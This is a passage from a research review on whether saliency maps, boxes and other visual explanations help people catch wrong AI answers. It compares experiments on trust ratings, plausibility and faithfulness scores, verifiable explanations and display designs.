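A highlight can also mislead people by drawing their attention away from evidence elsewhere. Psychologists studied this long before saliency maps existed, in experiments where a system marks the likely position of a target that a person has to find. Müller cites Yeh and Wickens (2001), who studied such cues in augmented reality, where a display adds marks to the user's view of a scene. In such experiments, correct cues help people find targets. But when the system is wrong, people who rely on its cues miss targets that are present and report targets that are absent, and misplaced cues can leave them worse off than no cues.

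Müller found the same in a factory inspection experiment she ran with Reindel and Stadtfeldt (2024). Simulated highlights in the wrong place made people less accurate than having no highlights, and did more damage than any other type of AI error in the study. She also reports that chess players could overlook important features of a position when a saliency map did not mark them.

These experiments mostly concern highlights that are misplaced or incomplete. Drawing attention to evidence does no harm when the highlight marks everything relevant, but it can mislead when the highlight marks real evidence and omits something else that matters, such as the kicker's third field goal in the Highlighted Chain of Thought experiment.

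Some experiments take this to an extreme by showing people only parts of an image. According to Müller, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found that, with pictures of faces, saliency maps that were easier to use also made people more likely to repeat the AI's errors. Stock and Cisse (2018) found that saliency maps made people agree more often with a classifier's wrong labels for adversarial images. These results suggest what might happen if a highlight held someone's full attention. In everyday use, people can still look elsewhere, and most experiments on AI highlights don't record whether they do.

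### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Experimental investigation of human acceptance of AI suggestions*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) had people accept or reject an AI's predictions. According to Müller, well-positioned maps that were easy to interpret led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

Müller's more detailed entry for this experiment attributes the increase in agreement to an extended kind of saliency map, and it lists no benefit or harm from ordinary maps compared with no explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that displays differ in persuasiveness than that heatmaps in general increase acceptance.

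Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) studied trust in a second experiment, reported in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*. In it, 209 people judged either whether a body shape was obese or whether a face looked drowsy. Some of the heatmaps came from models trained on pictures without backgrounds, and other people had rated these as fairly easy to interpret. The rest came from models that often focused on irrelevant details near the edges, and people found these harder to interpret.

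When participants had to accept or reject the AI's answers on drowsiness, the harder of the two tasks, showing a heatmap tended to lower their trust, but heatmaps that were easier to interpret raised it. This fits the idea that a sensible-looking highlight makes an AI seem more competent.

However, in the drowsiness task, people who considered the AI more reliable and competent accepted fewer of its answers. The researchers had told participants that the AI would learn from their responses, and suggest that those who trusted it may have wanted to teach it. The study also split its participants across 24 combinations of conditions, with about nine people in each, so its results depend heavily on a statistical model of how the variables affect each other.

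Cau and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern with images of digits. Müller reports that people shown saliency maps agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions, and less often with its high-confidence ones, than people shown no explanation. They were no more accurate overall. If the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy, the maps made people more trusting when they should have been more careful.

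This pattern is not always harmful. When the AI was confident but wrong, people did better with saliency maps than with example images, perhaps because the maps made them less willing to defer to its confidence. Agreement with the AI rose for some predictions and fell for others, so a general increase in agreement can't explain these results.

### Does precision itself persuade people?

A precise highlight could be more convincing than a vague one. A tight box around a small shadow suggests that the model has found something definite, while a broad patch over half a lung suggests a guess. But a tight box may also be easier to check because it is more specific. If a model misreads a number in a table, a box around that number makes the mistake easier to see than a box around the whole table.

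The ChestAId experiment varied the precision of its boxes together with the AI's stated confidence. Boxes were tighter when the confidence was between 80% and 94%, and looser when it was between 65% and 79%. If physicians had been more likely to accept advice with a tight box, the higher confidence shown next to it could have been the reason.

After correct advice, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only when the AI was highly confident, while radiologists did so only when its confidence was low. The example images also differed, showing more typical cases at high confidence and subtler ones at low confidence. The researchers report this breakdown only for correct advice, so it can't show whether tight boxes made wrong advice more convincing.

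Kayser and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question either. Their classifier divided each X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid, so all its heatmaps were coarse. The ratings measured how medically correct each heatmap was, not how sharply it marked a finding.

In another experiment, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) had radiologists diagnose bone fractures with either detailed saliency maps or maps that marked broad areas. Müller reports that the more experienced radiologists were more accurate with the detailed maps. Their higher accuracy doesn't rule out greater over-reliance.

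These experiments give some reason to think that the location of a highlight affects whether people accept a wrong answer. They don't show that precision does so by itself. An experiment that isolated precision could work as follows:

1. Collect right and wrong answers from a model, and find where the evidence for each question is. For half of the wrong answers, the model should have misread the right evidence. For the other half, it should have missed something in another part of the image.
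2. Draw a tight box and a loose box around the same evidence for each answer. Both boxes contain what the model looked at, so only their precision differs.
3. Show every answer in three versions, with the tight box, with the loose box and with no box. State the same confidence in all three.
4. Give each participant one randomly chosen version of each answer, and ask whether the answer is right.
5. Compare how often people accept right and wrong answers in each version.

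If tight boxes raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, their precision would be increasing acceptance bias. They might instead lead people to accept fewer answers that misread the boxed evidence but more that overlook evidence elsewhere, and an average over both kinds of wrong answer could hide this effect. A second version of the experiment could vary the stated confidence independently of the box to test whether high confidence makes a tight box more persuasive.

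People might read a tight box as a sign that the AI is confident, even when its stated confidence doesn't change. This is one way a precise highlight could make an answer more convincing, and the researchers could test this by asking participants how sure they thought the AI was.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers with a loose box and 45% with a tight one. Researchers would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers for each kind of box to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Even a rise from 40% to 50% would require nearly 400 judgements for each kind of box. In the ChestAId experiment, participants made only 191 diagnoses after wrong advice with tight and loose boxes combined.

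## Do trust ratings and automatic scores show whether a highlight works?

Experiments that large are expensive, so researchers usually ask people how much they trust or like a highlight, or have a computer score it, for example by how well it overlaps with the area a person would mark. Neither method measures whether people catch wrong answers, and both can favour less useful highlights.

These shortcuts are common. In *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, a talk on explainable AI, Stumpf complained that researchers never test many explanations with people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative test, 68 scored how plausible the explanations were, making plausibility the most common of 12 criteria.

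### What trust ratings measure

Grad-CAM's developers ran a trust experiment when they introduced the method. They compared two classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had labelled correctly. They showed 54 online workers the label with a highlight from each classifier and asked which classifier seemed more reliable. A score of 1 meant VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and a score of 2 meant it seemed clearly more reliable.

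VGG-16's average rating was 1.00 when the highlights came from Guided Backpropagation, an older method that mostly traces edges, and 1.27 when the developers combined that method with Grad-CAM. So people could pick the better classifier from its highlights, even though both classifiers gave the same answers. This could help someone choosing between two models. But every answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted wrong answers less. It also used only one pair of classifiers, and a preference for tidier highlights might have produced the same ratings.

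The developers also noticed that attractive highlights can be less informative. When a photograph contained two kinds of object, people correctly identified which one the highlight was meant to explain 44% of the time with a method called Guided Backpropagation and 53% with another called Deconvolution, although the developers found Guided Backpropagation's highlights more pleasing.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) studied how highlights affect people's estimates of a system's accuracy. They showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, labelled by a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw no highlights, another saw boxes on telling features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw boxes on the background and nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes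 by hand.

The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on 50 new pictures, which had no labels or boxes, and estimated its overall accuracy. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more failures than either of the other groups. They also gave lower accuracy estimates, but the difference was significant only when compared with students who had seen no boxes. Meaningful boxes did not raise estimates above those of students who had seen no boxes.

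The students could easily tell cats from dogs, so they had seen for themselves how often the classifier failed, yet the boxes still affected their opinion of it. Nourani and colleagues call the low estimates underestimates, which is correct for these pictures. But if a classifier seems to ignore the animal, it is reasonable to worry that it will fail on other pictures, as the wolf classifier did when there was no snow.

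The study provides little evidence about error detection. Each student who saw boxes saw only one kind throughout, either meaningful or meaningless, so the boxes couldn't help them tell which labels were wrong. The students could also already identify the wrong labels without help.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which nonsensical explanations were almost as persuasive as meaningful ones.

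### When more trust is good

Increased trust helps people judge answers only if trust rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. Physicians' speed of agreement with ChestAId is also a poor measure, because accepting bad advice quickly raises it too.

Jin and colleagues prove a related result for a simple case in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and decides alone. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy when deciding alone. Let t be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers. If the person's own judgement is equally accurate in all these cases, their combined accuracy is

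a × t + h × (1 − a × t − (1 − a) × f)

When t and f are equal, this is a weighted average of a and h, so the person and the AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. Without a highlight, the person accepts half of all answers, right or wrong. Two invented highlights change this in different ways:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Combined accuracy |
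|---|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 50% | 50% | 75.0% |
| Highlight A | 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| Highlight B | 90% | 50% | 84.6% |

Highlight A would probably get better trust ratings, since people accept more answers with it. But they would be more accurate if they always accepted the AI's answer, which is right 80% of the time. Only highlight B makes the person and the AI more accurate together than either is alone.

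In practice, people don't usually accept an answer outright or ignore it completely. They may reconsider their own view, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. But an average trust rating would still not show the difference between the two highlights.

### How automatic scores work

Overlap scores compare a highlight with an area that a person has marked. They measure plausibility, or how reasonable the highlight looks to a person. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, uses these scores to compare heatmaps with the areas where a radiologist would expect signs of disease. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility as one goal for explanations, partly because it should make people more willing to accept them.

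One problem with overlap scores is that people can reasonably mark the evidence for the same question in different places. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which discusses language models' explanations of their own answers, argues against treating a single human explanation as the standard when several are valid. Overlap scores also don't closely match people's judgements of fit. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more likely to say a heatmap fitted an object when the heatmap was too large than when it was too small, but the usual overlap score penalises both.

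A high overlap score doesn't mean the answers are right, either. Training made De Grandis and colleagues' model much better at placing boxes but no better at answering.

Other scores try to measure faithfulness, or whether a highlight shows what the model relied on. A common one, called deletion, works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by how strongly the heatmap marks them.
2. Black them out in that order, starting with the most strongly marked.
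3. Record how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. A faster fall gives a better score.

A similar score, insertion, starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is good, the model's confidence should rise quickly.

### Different measures, different winners

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three heatmap methods using trust ratings, tests of people's abilities and automatic scores. Their analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, and each person saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier would recognise that kind of object. They also predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

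| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimates of accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
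| Share of the heatmap inside a box around the object | 39% | 44% | 41% |

People trusted and liked Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME about equally. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two, and to significantly better predictions about single photographs than LIME. But Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, compared with two for Grad-CAM and one for LIME. Different methods scored best on deletion and insertion, even though both are supposed to measure faithfulness.

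Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may have come from how the study displayed the heatmaps. It laid Grad-CAM's over a clearly visible photograph and showed Guided Backpropagation's without one behind them, though participants could see the original just above. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any method helped. Participants predicted whether the classifier would succeed instead of checking its labels, and even with Grad-CAM they were not much better than chance on single photographs.

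Kares and colleagues also tested whether the automatic scores predicted how well people estimated accuracy. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, people's estimates were better when more of the heatmap was inside the box. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better when the deletion score was better. But for several other scores, such as LIME's insertion score, better scores went with worse estimates.

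These links are weak evidence for or against any score because they rest on only 12 kinds of object. The analysis accounted for differences in participants' skill, but not for some objects being easier than others. If the classifier's accuracy on ostriches happened to be easy to guess, any score that was high for the ostrich heatmaps would look useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where people did check labels, overlap scores did not predict how well people judged the labels.

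### What people and networks can recognise

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested highlights by hiding everything else. They took 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, and blacked out all but the most important 5% of each. They chose this 5% in four ways: from where people had looked, from areas people had outlined, with Grad-CAM, and with XRAI, which scores connected regions of a picture. They applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to the same network.

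In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a label and then one of these fragments, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels were always similar to the right one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers then gave the same fragments to the network and checked whether the right label was among its top five guesses out of 365 labels.

| What selected the visible 5% | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Network's successes, objects |
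|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| What people outlined | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

Whether Grad-CAM or XRAI heatmaps worked better for people depended on the picture. Grad-CAM did worse on objects because it often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. It did much better than XRAI on indoor scenes. In offices, XRAI often picked out a computer monitor, which looked like a dark square without its surroundings. An average over all the pictures would hide these differences.

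People did about equally well whether they saw the areas others had looked at or the areas others had outlined. The network did much better with the outlined areas, probably because the areas people had looked at were scattered blobs. This is a problem for scores like deletion and insertion, which also measure how a network responds to altered pictures. A poor score can partly reflect the shape of the visible pieces, even if they contain what a person needs.

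The network also succeeded on more pictures of objects with the outlines than with either of the methods meant to explain it, even though the people who drew the outlines knew nothing about how the network worked. A highlight can therefore do well on this kind of test without coming from the model. But this result comes from only 20 pictures of objects, and the network failed on every indoor scene when given parts of this size. When it was given larger parts of the indoor scenes, XRAI produced the best results, although it had been the worst method for people.

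Müller and colleagues asked 32 people to rate how well each fragment showed its category. These ratings mostly matched people's performance, and did so better than the trust ratings in the other studies. People rated Grad-CAM 6.7 out of 10 and XRAI 8.6 on objects, but 7.2 and 4.5 on indoor scenes. The match may have been closer because people had just done the task and were answering a specific question about what they could see. Still, recognising a lighthouse from a fragment is different from spotting a wrong label when the whole picture is visible.

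### Should highlights be plausible?

Jin and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't use plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. They examine six reasons for wanting plausible explanations:

1. Plausible explanations are easier to understand. Jin and colleagues agree that they can help, but say that implausible ones can be clear too. If a classifier recognises a bee by the flowers around it, a heatmap on the flowers with a caption explaining this is implausible but easy to understand.
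2. They make the model more transparent. The reply is that plausibility compares an explanation with what people think, while transparency depends on how well it matches the model.
3. They make the system more trustworthy. They can increase trust in a single answer, but some of those answers will be wrong. People who discover this may lose trust in the whole system.
4. People judge each other's explanations by whether they are plausible, so human explanations can be the standard for AI. But an explanation should show how the model decided, and a model may decide differently from a person.
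5. They show that the model has learned the right features. Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to produce plausible explanations may improve what it learns. However, switching to a different heatmap method changes nothing about the model.
6. They suggest that the answer is right. This holds only if right answers really do have more plausible explanations. In their earlier tests on two medical tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between right and wrong predictions.

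The last point matters most for detecting errors. The reply about transparency is less convincing because a faithful highlight will often be plausible too if the model has learned sensible features.

Jin and colleagues support their case with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours with the help of an AI and its heatmaps. The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, giving an average of 6.5 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it didn't. This fits the idea that plausible heatmaps persuade people, but surgeons who had already reached the same diagnosis as the AI had good reason to rate its heatmap highly. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for the surgeon's first opinion.

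They also compared 16 heatmap methods on brain scans and found that methods with more plausible heatmaps on average also produced more misleading ones, meaning plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, since only plausible heatmaps could count as misleading. The comparison also leaves out the benefit of more plausible heatmaps for right predictions. In another study of brain tumours, Jin and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between a heatmap's plausibility and the quality of the prediction, so plausibility can sometimes be a modest guide to prediction quality.

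The best reply to Jin and colleagues is that people can't use a highlight they don't understand. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) notes that even an accurate explanation can be jarring if it doesn't fit human logic. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that an explanation at odds with how people think can discourage them from using a helpful system. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may benefit more from an explanation that makes sense in context than from full detail about the algorithm.

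This is a good reason to make highlights clear, but not to make them match what people expect. A heatmap on the snow behind a husky is easy to understand, and its implausibility is a useful warning. If developers chose a method that moved the highlight from the snow to the dog, its plausibility score would rise and users would lose the warning. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the useful ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly argues that people want an explanation to help them understand a decision, not to persuade them that it is correct.

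Some faithful highlights are harder to justify, such as one on a nondescript patch of fur. A viewer may be unable to tell whether the model has found a subtle clue or made a mistake. Making the highlight look more plausible would hide that uncertainty without resolving it.

Jin and colleagues suggest that plausibility scores would be better used to check whether highlights score higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Developers could do this with little effort before testing a highlighting method with people. But a method that passes would help only if people took an implausible highlight as a sign that the answer might be wrong and acted on it, which they didn't clearly do in Chu and colleagues' experiment.

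## Which changes to the display help people reject wrong answers?

A highlight can help people reject wrong answers only if checking an answer with it takes less effort than working out the answer alone. Otherwise people may as well ignore the highlight or accept the answer unchecked. Researchers have tried several displays that might make checking easier or more likely. Showing people a score based on a second model's checks improved their judgement most, but those participants could not see the image. Marking where a bird resembles known birds also helped people reject wrong species, though largely by making them more cautious.

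### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall.

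The path doesn't have to be faithful for this to work, because people can check it just as easily when the AI found the exit by some other method.

If a drawn path crosses a wall, that path fails, but another might work. Fok and Weld also imagine an AI that picks one of three exits as the nearest and draws the path to it. They expect the drawn path to help much less in this case, because people would still have to find the paths to the other two exits.

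Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. It did in five cases, and in those, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. People with the AI did not outperform both in the 21 cases where the explanation didn't allow verification. In the other three, they outperformed both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and few of the experiments used images.

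Getting a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone is also a different goal from catching the AI's errors. In one example, an AI is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell whether its answer is right. With the AI's help, one person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and the other's from 50% to 55%. Both reject every wrong answer, but the first person is more often able to replace it with a correct one.

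### Mazes with a drawn path

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how much effort matters in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

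| Comparison | Size of maze | Effect on accepting wrong exits |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no path | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or no path | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or no path | 50 × 50 | People accepted fewer with the path |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | People accepted fewer with the highlighted path |
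| Written directions or no path | All sizes | No difference |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 340 people. In the largest mazes, people were more likely to accept a wrong exit without the path. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), which appears to be in log-odds and would make the odds nearly six times as high. People were also more accurate overall with the path. In the small mazes, they could find the exit themselves about as easily as they could check the path.

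Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted path, but people have to trace them through the maze step by step, which seems to have cancelled the benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Suppose a right answer is worth B, the AI is right with probability p, and a person who checks is right with probability q. Checking is then worthwhile if it costs less than

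(q − p) × B

When researchers offered 114 people both a 50-cent and a one-cent bonus for right answers, people accepted fewer wrong exits for the larger bonus. If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking catches every error, checking adds an average of 10 cents per answer at the larger bonus, but only a fifth of a cent at the smaller one.

Under this formula, if the AI is right 98% of the time, checking is worth only one cent of effort, even with the 50-cent bonus. So as a model becomes more accurate, checking its answers has to take less effort to be worthwhile, unless mistakes also have worse consequences.

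In another experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. People accepted none of the wrong exits in this version, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong exits each. The change also has limited practical use, because software must detect the illegal move to colour the path, and it could then simply label the path as invalid.

### A total on an invoice and a bird on a branch

A box around the total on an invoice can make an answer easier to check, because a person can read the number there instead of searching several pages. But a box around a bird saves much less effort, because the person still has to identify the species.

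Whether a highlight helps people check an answer depends on the question rather than the type of highlight, as Fok and Weld show with two examples. In the first, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence stating this, which settles the question if the source is reliable. In the second, an AI answers that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, so the highlighted praise is not enough to judge the answer.

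Some invoice questions are more like the film review. If someone asks for the largest charge, a box around one charge doesn't show that the others are smaller. CoExVQA is designed to read its answer only from the box it cites, but the person still has to check that the box is around the right line.

The maze results therefore apply best to questions that people can answer by looking at the marked area. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that, unlike the paths in their mazes, highlights on patches of an image give incomplete information about a model's behaviour. For questions about birds, a display has to provide some of the knowledge that people lack.

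### Matching the bird to known birds

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to provide that knowledge by showing people which parts of a photograph match parts of labelled photographs. Their classifier CHM-Corr works as follows:

1. Find the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one as a whole.
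2. Divide the new photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, and find the matching patch in each of the 50.
3. Score each training photograph by its five best matches, counting only patches that seem important.
4. Choose the most common label among the 20 photographs with the highest scores.
5. Show people up to five of the photographs with that label, with boxes around the matching patches.

The boxes are faithful by design because the classifier uses these matches to choose the label. They also let people compare the matched parts. If the classifier has matched the bird's belly to a striped belly, anyone can check whether the bird's belly has stripes.

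In the test, people accepted or rejected labels for birds of 200 species, and about half of the labels were wrong. About 60 people used each display. All participants saw the classifier's confidence and, before each decision, six example photographs of the predicted species.

People who saw CHM-Corr's matches rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people who had no explanation. But they accepted fewer correct labels, 86.0% compared with 89.9%. Overall, they were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 65.5%.

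These groups judged labels from different classifiers on different photographs, so the boxes may not explain the whole difference. A better comparison is with people who saw the same kind of CHM-Corr display without the boxes. They were right 65.7% of the time, so the boxes added four percentage points. With a second matching method, EMD-Corr, the boxes added 3.5 points. Both gains were statistically significant.

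On everyday ImageNet pictures, the boxes made no significant difference with either method. People can usually recognise these objects without help, so the boxes save them little effort.

The benefit for birds also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Compared with no explanation, CHM-Corr's display raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when the classifier's label was wrong and lowered it by 3.9 points when the label was right. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less than about 76% of the time. CHM-Corr was right on 83% of the full set of test photographs. At that rate, the display would lower people's overall accuracy by about 1.2 points if they behaved as they did in the experiment.

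### Letting people steer the model

Another idea is to let people test the model. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) let people choose which patches CHM-Corr used. For example, a person could select a bird's beak and body and see whether the classifier still chose the same species. They could repeat this as often as they liked before accepting or rejecting the original label.

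The researchers recruited 18 people with expertise in machine learning, who made 1,400 decisions in total.

| | Fixed patches | Patches people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but there is no sign that giving people control over the patches helped them reject wrong labels.

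Participants seem to have treated a label's stability as a sign that it was correct. They rejected a wrong label 52.6% of the time when it stayed the same after they changed the patches, compared with 65.4% when the classifier switched to the right species. Stability can be a useful clue, as it was when Mann and colleagues asked vision-language models the same question ten times. But a classifier that consistently confuses two species will give the same wrong label whichever patches people choose.

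Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues suggest that steering the classifier towards particular parts of an image might work better on cluttered scenes. The birds in their images were mostly large and well centred, so the classifier was usually already using a sensible part of the image.

### Showing what the model saw

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried to show what a classifier saw as well as where it looked. Their method finds recurring visual features, which they call concepts, in a classifier's internal calculations:

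1. Cut many photographs with the same predicted label into smaller crops.
2. Run each crop through part of the classifier, which turns it into a list of positive numbers. Stack the lists into a table, A.
3. Find two smaller tables of positive numbers, U and W, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W describes one concept, and U records how much of each concept a crop contains.
4. Vary the amount of each concept and measure how much the classifier's output changes. This shows which concepts matter most.
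5. Draw a separate heatmap for each important concept, and show it with crops that contain a lot of that concept.

In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't show why. CRAFT marks two concepts, one that looks like dirt and one that looks like the ski trousers people often wear to shovel snow. The classifier apparently mistook the astronaut's suit for winter clothing.

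Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on Colin and colleagues' three tasks, and it significantly improved on earlier methods in two. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, the score was people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had studied without explanations. On this scale, Grad-CAM scored about 1.34 with huskies and wolves in the original experiment.

These tasks measured how well people could predict the classifier's answers, so the gains don't show that people would reject more wrong answers. The astronaut example is also a poor test of this, because anyone can see the label is wrong without knowing about the trousers. Concepts might be more useful for birds, because someone who sees that the classifier relied on a "striped belly" could check whether the bird has one.

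### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A display can also make people think before they accept an answer, by having them give their own answer first or wait to see the AI's explanation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. It makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, but unlike the path through the maze, it doesn't make the answer easier to check.

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it made people follow fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

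The experiment used photographs of food, and the explanations listed ingredients instead of marking the image, so it doesn't show how cognitive forcing would work with highlights. Asking people for their own answer first could stop them from treating a well-placed box as confirmation, because they would already have an opinion to compare with the model's. This wouldn't help people who don't know the answer and can't work it out from the image.

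A first look without the AI does not by itself prevent over-reliance. Physicians in the ChestAId experiment had one and still usually gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice.

### Scores from a second model

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that gives people new information about whether an answer is right. The study looked at people who rely on a vision-language model without seeing the image, as many blind users do. Its method scores the model's written explanation in two ways.

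The first score, visual fidelity, measures how well the explanation matches the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, and a second vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. Software hides the answers wherever they appear in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option. If P₀ is the support for the model's answer and P_j the support for option j, the score is

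P₀ / Σ P_j

where the sum covers all the options, including the model's own answer.

In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows and answers "noon" when the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock, without giving the time on it, and shadows that supposedly show the sun at its highest point. The second model confirms only half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", so contrastiveness is 0.57. The combined score is the product of the two, about 0.29, which is a clear warning that the answer may be wrong.

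The researchers tested the scores on 100 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Thirty people saw only the model's answer and explanation, and another 30 also saw the combined score, labelled as the AI's confidence. The score raised accuracy from 59.1% to 70.2% and reduced the share of wrong answers that people believed from 60.7% to 45.3%. People who saw the score also disbelieved fewer right answers.

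These gains might be much smaller for people who can see the image, because they could look at the clock themselves and wouldn't need a score to notice that the explanation had left out the time. The experiment also had no highlights.

The benefit probably came from information the second model added. GPT-4o checked details for a much weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, so the score helped detect errors, like the error maps that Ray and colleagues added to attention maps. When He and colleagues changed the label on the score, people's accuracy hardly changed. It depended on how closely the scores tracked whether answers were right.

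Showing people LLaVA's own confidence, a simpler number, might have helped too, but the researchers didn't test whether it would have helped as much. On questions from the same collection, this confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although it did not on a harder set.

### Keeping the evidence within reach

People can verify an answer only if they look at the evidence. Boxes on an image are already in view, but many systems link to a separate document, which people often don't open. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

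Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away on the same screen. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with two passages of evidence, and participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

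With this layout, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and three never opened any. Written explanations made people less likely to open every passage. Among people who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% and 57% in two groups that also had an explanation.

Those who read less did not make significantly different decisions. People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations may have summarised the passages well enough to replace some of the reading.

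All participants had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than rejecting a verdict. Still, the contrast with links suggests that a system answering from a long document should show the cited part of the page next to the answer, rather than a page number or a link.

Easy access to the evidence also changed how people used the AI. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked people to judge the AI's verdict instead. Ignoring the AI may be sensible for someone who only wants the right answer when the evidence is short and clear.

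### Better judgement or more caution?

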